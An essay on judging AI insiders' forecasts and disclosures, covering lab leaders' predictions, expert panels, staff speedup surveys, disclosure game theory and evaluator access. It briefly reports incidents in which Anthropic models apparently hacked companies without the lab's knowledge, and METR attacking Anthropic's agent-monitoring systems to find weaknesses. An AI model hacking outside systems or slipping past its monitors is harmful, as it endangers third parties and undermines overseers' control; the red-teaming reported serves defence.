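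By September he was saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, concluded that Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code had not come true at Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every throwaway script would bring the company's figure closer to 90%, but few listeners would have understood Amodei that way. Testing the forecast only at Anthropic was generous, because he had seemed to be talking about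 code in general. When The Information asked Claude about the forecast, Claude gave it an F.

The post's author also estimated how much this miss should count against Amodei. He took Amodei to mean that there was about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss. He thought his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning that he would have given a miss slightly more than twice the probability, or just over 70%. That is a modest advantage, and one miss of this kind is weak evidence about a forecaster.

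The author expected the 90% to take nine to 15 months. On 13 March, a year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI was probably writing at least 90% of all new code. The blogger had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it, but instead called Amodei's remarks "too facile" and not exactly wrong. He offered no data. If he was right, Amodei foresaw a change that most people would have dismissed, but the change took two or three times as long as Amodei expected.

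Amodei's remarks to Benioff, seven months after the forecast, are harder to excuse because they overstated how much of Anthropic's code AI was already writing. Few people were better placed than he was to find out the true share. An Anthropic employee made the same claim at a conference.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman announced OpenAI's goal of creating an automated research intern in a livestream in October 2025. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he called the goal "plausible" and described it as part of the "core thrust" of the company's research. The Information reported at the time that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expected the intern by September 2026. Expecting the intern is a stronger forecast than calling it plausible, so a success a year later is better evidence of Pachocki's accuracy than of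 Altman's.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal of an AI intern "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take an experienced person several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, read this as a sign that only a few people were comfortable managing many agents at once.

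According to the same post, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Human interns need supervision too, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's claim. But OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the result itself, and a stricter judge could have failed the system on this evidence.

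This forecast counts as correct, but a company can bring about something it makes the core of its research, whereas Amodei couldn't decide how much code the world's programmers would have AI write. OpenAI's staff also presumably had a fair idea in October 2025 of what their next models would do.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made its most ambitious forecast in a written statement to the White House's science office. The company defined powerful AI as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". Amodei wrote in an essay that such a system could also work alone for days or weeks, as a smart employee would.

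Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, made Anthropic's forecast possible to check. It interprets "powerful AI" as AI that could do all or nearly all AI research, and most remote scientific research and office work, without human help. The forecast fails if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. If the best systems stay inside the labs, outsiders may have to wait longer to find out. The author took Anthropic to mean a chance of about 50% and put his own at 6%.

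He then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen before then. Research engineers would be almost three times as productive by June 2026 and about five times as productive by September, when AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months. By December, AI would fully automate research engineering.

The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's staff have reported larger speed-ups than this path requires, but in August OpenAI's agents were still getting human help with many tasks shorter than a day. In mathematics, AI may already meet Anthropic's standard. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified within a day. Whether AI can meet the standard in "most disciplines"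 remains open, because mathematics is only one discipline and a machine can check its results.

The sceptic's main argument has weakened. He relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a skilled person. The trend pointed to three-hour tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, almost eight months early, and Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February. This doesn't yet make 6% a bad forecast, but anyone who adopted it because of his argument should probably have raised it.

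### Experts outside the labs

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from several hundred experts, as well as from members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. In 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most resemble the panel's "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in weeks. Several lab leaders expected something like this before 2030.

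Most of the panel's questions run to 2027, 2030 or 2040. The one that has most clearly been answered in substance is whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a year later, and the Riemann proof followed in November.

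This favours the lab leaders, especially Hassabis. He predicted the right problem and was off by about two months on the date, although another company solved it. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the prize problems. Some experts who gave high forecasts cited Hassabis, while those who gave low ones generally ignored him or dismissed what companies say.

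The experts' error was probably smaller than it looks. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, and a quarter of the panel gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Many low forecasters also noted that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so they may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded as well as when the mathematics would be solved. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI won't seek the prize money.

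Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, asked a harder question, about an AI that works independently and gets its proof into a peer-reviewed journal. The median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. Forecasters were more clearly wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still predicted 2035 a week before the announcement. Anyone at Anthropic who knew how the work was going could have beaten that forecast by nine years, though they would perhaps have known only weeks before the public.

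Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked a second question, about the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR released a result for Mythos Preview that was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

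Outsiders have done better on some other tests. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

FrontierMath shows how insiders can have an edge in forecasting by seeing results early. The best public score was 2% until OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score of 24%. In early December, an OpenAI employee who had seen o3's results could have forecast 2025 scores much better than an outsider could, but by Christmas both knew the 24% score.

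Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters in an earlier tournament also underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. LEAP's members have since raised their estimates of AI's importance slightly. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert still expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century, although the panel's definition is demanding.

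Working in the industry seems to have made little difference to these forecasts. LEAP's experts include technical staff at frontier labs, but Murphy and colleagues found that industry professionals predicted much the same as economists, policy researchers and academic computer scientists. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The industry group is small and not everyone in it works at a lab, so the panel could have missed a real difference. But the result suggests that forecasts differ more between lab leaders and everyone else than between insiders and outsiders. Leaders see more than their staff do and also have more to gain from sounding confident.

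### What took insiders by surprise

OpenAI's staff didn't foresee how the public would respond to ChatGPT, but they knew far better than most of their field what such a model could do. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a survey of about 740 AI researchers that ended three months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers expected five of the survey's milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met all five, according to the survey's judges. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022, at about the time those researchers were answering.

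Secrecy does not explain all of the researchers' mistakes, because outsiders can also be years behind on public news. The researchers predicted that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although it had already publicly beaten a former champion in 2019.

The quality of DeepSeek V3 surprised staff at American labs because it came from a rival whose work they couldn't see. They had earlier misjudged how customers would respond to ChatGPT. Insiders have also been wrong about their own schedules, as Google was with Gemini 3.5 Pro. They have been most accurate about what models they have already built can do, which is also what they learn first.

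### Can employees tell how much AI helps them?

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much faster Claude makes them. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, staff reported speedups of 20–40%. Two months later, heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median speedup of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The average for Mythos Preview was fourfold, and staff reported a twelvefold speedup in informal polls later in 2026. The models improved a lot over that year, but Anthropic also asked different people different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

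People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion, a reported fourfold gain would really be somewhat under threefold. But nobody knows whether the error grows in proportion, and most of the developers in the trial had little experience with the AI tools.

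METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, and its estimates shifted towards a speed-up. By then, some developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the new estimates of the speed-up may be too low.

In May 2026 METR cited this research in its criticism of the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more with few respondents. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field.

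Counting output avoids self-deception but creates other problems. In METR's trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code with it, so some of the extra code at a lab is probably padding. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. One commenter, who would be surprised by a productivity gain of less than fourfold, objected that engineers are responsible for the code they merge. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company notes that they also had more computing power and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

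The self-reports look less inflated than they did a year ago, because Cotra found the twelvefold gain reported in the polls roughly consistent with METR's November result. That finding depends on her model's assumptions, and it doesn't show that the staff who earlier reported two- or fourfold gains were right.

### Two leaks about OpenAI

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The report linked the discovery to a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Although this ability was modest, some staff saw it as a sign of much greater abilities to come.

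The reports were right about the technology. OpenAI released o1 ten months later, and it was strongest on multi-step problems in subjects such as mathematics. The suggestions that the work led to Altman's dismissal and could threaten humanity have held up less well. Board members later attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in him, and o1 was a major advance but not a threat to humanity. A careful reader could have learned that OpenAI had made progress on reasoning and that its researchers were excited, but not when a product would appear or how good it would be.

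In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had disappointed some people working on it, and that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Altman responded that "there is no wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The model was expensive and did worse on hard mathematics than the company's smaller reasoning models, and within months OpenAI announced that it would stop offering it to developers.

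The leak was accurate, but many readers wrongly took one disappointing model as evidence that AI progress was ending. Six weeks later, o3 scored twelve times the previous best on FrontierMath. Altman's reply was also true, but readers could just as easily mistake it for a denial that Orion had a problem. The sources knew how one project was going, but to forecast the field they would also have needed to know about the reasoning team's work, and labs restrict that kind of information.

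### Betting on release dates

Prediction markets let people bet on events such as whether a company will release a model by a certain date. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on these markets. OpenAI didn't disclose the bets, so outsiders can't tell how much the information was worth or how often it was right.

The case is still some evidence that insiders know useful things about the near future. An employee who learns on Monday that a launch is set for Thursday can profit by betting on it, even if everyone else finds out on Thursday. Such bets are better evidence of what someone believes than a chief executive's forecasts, since the bettor loses money by being wrong. But winning a bet that pays out within weeks is no evidence that the employee can forecast events two years away.

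### Had insiders already told everyone?

Many close observers, including Greenblatt and METR's own team, were surprised when METR reported in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz was surprised that they hadn't expected it. He argued that people with secret information were "already shouting from the rooftops" that it pointed to fast and dangerous progress. In his view, outsiders should have believed them, and anyone who changed their mind a great deal in November had made a mistake earlier.

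He has a good case. OpenAI had written in September that AI tools were "meaningfully accelerating" its research, and Anthropic had published an estimate of its own speed-up. Both companies had the data, and an outsider who believed their public statements would have been closer to METR's answer than one who relied on Greenblatt's forecast.

But lab leaders had been predicting fast progress for years, and a source who always predicts fast progress will be right whenever progress is fast. Suppose insiders say progress is speeding up 95% of the time when it is, and 80% of the time when it isn't. Someone who starts at even odds and hears them say so should raise the probability that progress is speeding up to only 54%, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54. If insiders said it only 20% of the time when it wasn't true, the probability would rise to 83%. These rates are invented, but Amodei's claim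 that his forecast about code had come true suggests that insiders say it well over 20% of the time when it isn't true.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, which makes other labs' reports of one more informative than if every lab had made the same claim. Insiders' most emphatic public claims were mostly about the direction of the effect. For its size, outsiders had Anthropic's August risk report, but the public version left out how close the company's private estimate was to a twofold speed-up. Anyone who read only the official documents and ignored the interviews would have underestimated the effect.

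A short record can also make forecasters look better than they are. Alexander notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 looked remarkably accurate six years later, with as many milestones arriving early as late. In the 2022 survey, all nine milestones that AI had reached came earlier than predicted. He suspects that people tend to name dates a comfortable distance away, whatever the year, and look wise when progress happens to match. Lab leaders may have the same habit but name nearer dates. It made Amodei look rash about code in 2025, though similar instincts looked like foresight by late 2026.

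## How should an outside analyst weigh what an insider says?

Most people at AI labs have made too few checkable predictions for an outsider to judge them by their record. An analyst who reads an interview or hears a rumour has to judge it by its circumstances instead. Five questions cover most of what matters:

- What could the speaker have seen?
- What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim?
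- What does the speaker lose if it is wrong?
- How specific is the claim, and does it have a date?
- Did other people who say the same thing learn it independently?

A claim by Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, is good practice for weighing what insiders say. He told a US House committee in June 2025 that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He had seen Anthropic's unreleased models and its plans for the next ones, which would help him forecast the next few months but would help much less with the next 18. He was asking Congress both to help America win the AI race and to deal with the risks, and a near date made both requests more urgent. Lying to Congress is a crime, but nobody could prosecute him over a belief about what "could" happen. The date is fairly specific, but "buildable" is vague enough that he could still defend the claim if nobody had built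 such a system by 2027.

Anthropic had given the White House the same dates three months earlier. An analyst who treated the testimony as a second insider's opinion would count one company's forecast twice. The testimony shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to repeat their forecast to Congress, but it adds little evidence that the forecast was right.

### Why boasts are vague

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from someone who knows more, wants something slightly different and loses nothing by speaking. Economists call what such a speaker says cheap talk. In the paper's best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to guess it exactly, but the speaker wants the guess to be somewhat too high.

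Suppose the number measures how much AI has sped up a lab's research, and an executive wants outsiders to believe a figure 0.1 above the true one. If outsiders took exact figures at face value, an executive who knew the true figure was 0.5 would say 0.6. Outsiders would learn to subtract 0.1, so the executive would add more, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

A vaguer statement can still be informative. Suppose the executive says "slow" when the true number is below 0.3 and "fast" when it is above. Outsiders then guess the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "slow" and 0.65 for "fast". An executive who knows the number is exactly 0.3 wants them to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. The executive prefers the guess of 0.15 when the number is below 0.3 and the guess of 0.65 when it is above, so lying never helps. With a bias of 0.1, outsiders can't learn anything more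 precise than which of the two ranges the number is in. With a bias of 0.25 or more, they learn nothing.

This may be why lab leaders' remarks have been a better guide to whether research is speeding up than to the size of the speedup. The model also implies that an unflattering answer is more informative: in the example, "slow" leaves a range of 0.3, while "fast" leaves 0.7. But the analyst has to know which answer is unflattering. A lab wants to sound fast when it is raising money, but it may want to sound slow when it writes to a safety regulator.

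Few insiders can lie without any risk to themselves. An engineer who exaggerates to friends loses their trust, and investors can sue over a false statement in a securities filing such as Anthropic's S-1. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a public statement can be more believable than a private one, because a lie that pleases one audience may harm the speaker with another. For example, investors might like to read in the S-1 that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but regulators can read it too.

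### When silence is bad news

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener can't check anything the speaker says. Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, deal with sellers who can prove what they say. These sellers can stay silent but can't lie.

Suppose labs have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everybody knows that each lab has one. If all the labs stay silent, outsiders assume each scores about 50, the average, so labs above 50 gain by publishing. Outsiders then assume the remaining labs average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence.

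The argument holds only if publishing has no downside for the lab. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) analyses what happens when it does. Suppose that publishing a score also helps competitors, and that this hurts the lab as much as losing 20 points. A lab with a score of 40 then gains nothing by publishing, because it ends up with the equivalent of 20, the average that outsiders assume for silent labs. Every lab with a score below 40 stays silent.

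| Cost of publishing | Labs that stay silent | Average score of the silent labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 |
| 20 | Those below 40 | 20 |
| 40 | Those below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

The scores are invented, but the last row describes a real problem. When disclosure would do enough harm to a lab, good and bad labs both keep quiet, so an analyst learns nothing from their silence. Exposing trade secrets is one such harm, and outsiders rarely know how large it would be. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report are therefore only weak evidence that the missing parts were alarming.

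Labs also have less innocent reasons for silence. Charnock and colleagues point out that a lab describing its internal use of AI might reveal its working methods to competitors, but might also attract scrutiny by admitting how little human supervision its models get. An outsider can't tell which of these concerns is keeping a lab silent.

An analyst can infer more from a lab's silence when the innocent explanation for it is weak. Competition doesn't easily explain why a lab won't tell a regulator something in confidence, and it is a weaker excuse once a rival has published the same kind of information. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked companies without its knowledge, and complained that it had not released the logs. In a follow-up letter released by the same office, they noted that on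 26 August OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident, and asked Anthropic for one "of comparable depth". OpenAI's report made it harder to argue that such details are too sensitive to publish. Anthropic could still have had a good reason for withholding them, such as protecting the companies its models had hacked, and it had agreed to an independent review by METR.

### Putting numbers on a claim

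The analyst can use Bayes's rule to turn these judgements into a probability that the claim is true. This requires a starting probability and estimates of how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false. A speaker with a lot to gain is more likely to make a false claim, and one with a lot to lose is less likely to.

To take illustrative numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's research has sped up sharply, and then hears an insider say that it has. Suppose also that insiders would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 1.6 (80% ÷ 50%) gives 48 to 70, or a probability of about 41%.

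| What the analyst has heard | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 30% |
| One insider's claim | 1.6 | 41% |
| Three reports of that claim, wrongly treated as independent | 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 4.1 | 64% |
| The claim, plus a separate costly statement | 1.6 × 6 = 9.6 | 80% |
| The claim, plus silence from someone free to make the costly statement | 1.6 × 0.44 = 0.71 | 23% |

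The 64% is wrong because the second and third reports would have appeared whether or not the insider was right. An analyst could easily make this mistake with an interview published on 29 November 2026, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) for some of the lab's recent gains. An analyst looking for confirmation could have found The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and an Arabic version by موريس (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*. All three appear to go back to one conversation with the *Financial Times*. One article uses "major factor" and another "significant factor", which makes them look more independent than they are.

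Sources can also share data without quoting each other. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on automation and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, "lining up with other methods". METR's work on Anthropic also relied on company data, though METR analysed the data itself and interviewed staff. Its agreement therefore adds some evidence, but if Anthropic's scores are wrong, both estimates may be wrong.

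The fourth row assumes a statement that an insider makes at a personal loss, such as one from an employee who gives up shares to be free to speak. The insider would make it with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. The 0.1 matters most. If that probability were 0.3, because disgruntled people often accept a loss to attack their old employer, the result would be 58% instead of 80%.

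The same person's silence lowers the analyst's probability from 41% to 23%, but only if the person knew the answer and was free to speak. If a contract would have kept them quiet either way, the probability stays at 41%.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as its first finding on automated research. In his interview about six weeks later, Kavukcuoglu seemed to tell investors and the public that self-improvement was working, after his company had told safety experts that it wasn't making much difference.

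Both statements could be sincere. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of making a better model, and AI can greatly speed up one part of that process without changing the total time much. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the time and AI doubles its speed. The whole process then takes 87.5% as long, so the pace rises by about 14%, which a noisy measure of progress might not show. According to The News International, AI did about three-quarters or more of the work in 91% of Google's code changes in September, up from 44% in April. People still had to guide or contribute to 88% of changes.

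The pace may also have changed between the two statements. 龙, in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the company saw a "steep" turning point once its own developers had Argon. He said that within four weeks Google's code output rose by 30% and engineers undid about a third fewer changes. If the pace did change, the October report could be right about the summer and Kavukcuoglu about the autumn.

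A less charitable reading is that Google told each audience what suited the company. A safety report that found rapid acceleration would invite demands for stricter safeguards. In the interview, Kavukcuoglu had good reason to make Google sound successful, because it had missed two release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer and its parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. Longport's *Google DeepMind executive* quotes the lab's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, as calling recursive self-improvement "a core component of the entire investment logic".

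The two accounts conflict most over causes. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the October report attributed Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. Kavukcuoglu gave AI's help a much larger role but didn't put a number on it, so nobody can show that he was wrong.

The October report deserves more weight on the size of the effect, because it contains measurements that outsiders can hold Google to. The interview is some evidence that AI now helps with more of the work. Kavukcuoglu had been more cautious a few days earlier. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports him saying on DeepMind's own podcast that AI agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and run their own experiments for the next Gemini, but that full self-improvement is still far away.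 The lab hasn't disclosed what share of the budget the agents control, a figure that would be more useful to an analyst than the phrase "major factor".

Pichai also said that Google's cloud business is giving up short-term revenue so that DeepMind has enough computing power. This is better evidence of what the company believes than either description of its research, because Google pays for the decision. The decision shows that Google expects frontier models to be valuable, though the company may be wrong. Google would probably make the same choice even if people were still doing nearly all the research.

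### The employees' letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out on 28 July, and Stan (2026) covered it that day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It now has 1,171 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which readers could easily miss if they saw only a headline such as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

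The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. If each signature were just 1% more likely when AI research was close to automation than when it wasn't, treating all 1,171 as independent would multiply the odds that it was close more than 100,000-fold, which is absurd. The signatures aren't independent, because the signatories read the same text, work at a handful of companies and know who else has signed. The letter also doesn't show how many people declined to sign.

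The letter's wording is cautious enough for people with very different views to agree with it. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research, and an employee could accept this while thinking the companies are mistaken. Laura Weidinger of Google began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate, a reason that doesn't depend on any secret.

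The best argument that the signatories were sincere is that many of them own shares in companies whose value depends on rapid progress, and a working system for pacing AI could lower that value. They also signed under their own names.

But signing the letter was probably safe. Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's Sekhon all signed, so few employees of those companies can have feared losing their jobs for it. The request would also bind competitors, and it requires nothing of the companies until somebody builds the tools. A warning that AI will soon be enormously powerful is also good publicity for a company selling it. Sekhon's signature is consistent with either sincere concern or self-interest. At an AI summit at the University of California, Berkeley, he described self-improvement as central to the case for the spending, and in the letter he asked the government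 for a way to control its pace. Someone who expects self-improvement to work could sincerely do both.

Some of the comments are more useful to an analyst than the letter. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on evaluating AI capabilities for three years and is now at Google, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Evaluators see test results before the public, and he gained little by admitting surprise. But his comment gives no number or date, so it supports the view that progress sped up but not any particular estimate. The letter as a whole is good evidence that many insiders worry about automated research, but weak evidence about when it will arrive.

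### Amodei's slowdown and Sacks's reply

On 12 September Amodei published an essay that called on AI companies to slow their release of increasingly powerful systems. Leaders of other large AI companies soon added their support, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out legislation. Under this legislation, the government could block risky training, evaluators would work inside the labs, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that established companies were seeking rules to serve their own interests.

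Sacks has a plausible case. Large companies can afford risk assessments and outside testing more easily than start-ups can. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also tend to keep the leading companies, including Anthropic, ahead. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and cut its prices, so Amodei has not slowed his own company much while waiting for the law. Support from rival chief executives makes a scheme to benefit only Anthropic less likely, but they could all gain from rules that kept newcomers out.

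Some evidence also suggests that the proposal is sincere. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay what used to be four to six months of progress. The proposal would also let outsiders see things that the company now redacts. A firm that wanted only to burden small competitors could ask for rules that affected it less. And if Anthropic slowed down on its own, it might lose the lead to a rival, which is the problem the employees described in their letter.

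Others have criticised Amodei for asking for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, which discusses an earlier essay, objects to his plan to start with transparency and add binding rules later. California took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass SB 53, a fairly light law, and Amodei was warning that governments might need stronger rules in less than a year. On this argument, he would ask for more if he believed his own warnings. But he may have asked for what he thought Congress would pass, and the November plan went well beyond transparency.

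Sacks also loses little if his charge about Amodei's motives is wrong. He has an interest in making it, as a venture capitalist who serves an administration that has favoured light regulation. He didn't need inside information to make the charge, so it isn't evidence about whether research at Anthropic is speeding up. Amodei could be seeking an advantage and still be right about the danger. METR's assessment is much better evidence on whether he is right, because METR doesn't profit from Anthropic's sales.

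### What keeps insiders quiet

Almost every lab employee signs a confidentiality agreement, which can cover facts that are not trade secrets. Kelsey Piper reported for Vox in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement barred them from mentioning it, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed.

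Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the story came out, but he had decided before he knew it would. An employee is unlikely to risk more than this to speak freely. His refusal shows that he was sincere and cared about being free to criticise OpenAI, but not that his forecasts were accurate.

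Owning shares can discourage employees from criticizing their company, even if they have signed nothing unusual. An engineer whose savings are mostly in her employer's stock would lose money if she convinced the public that the company is reckless. She may also like her colleagues, believe in the company's mission, or hope to work with the same people elsewhere. These pressures distort what outsiders hear. Current employees who speak publicly tend to say what their employers can accept, while former employees who speak are more likely to be unhappy. Former employees' knowledge of models also goes out of date within months.

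The law protects only some of this speech. SB 53 covers employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

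Other laws are broader in some respects. California protects employees in general who report a suspected violation of the law to the government. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Federal rules also forbid companies to stop staff from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission. This protection matters more as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public.

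None of these laws gives an employee a general right to tell a journalist how fast research is going. An engineer who learns that her lab's pace has doubled may have no violation to report and no specific danger to describe, even though outsiders would badly want to know. An analyst should therefore infer very little from the absence of whistleblowers.

### Evaluators or a subpoena?

Independent evaluators can get around some of these limits, because they see the evidence themselves and can question staff with the company's permission. They can also find things that no insider knew. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards, and used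 the results to strengthen those safeguards.

This arrangement is weak because it depends on the lab's consent. Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish, and a lab with something to hide can decline to invite anyone. By Grossman and Milgrom's logic, a refusal should look bad once several labs have accepted, but a lab can still say it is protecting its secrets.

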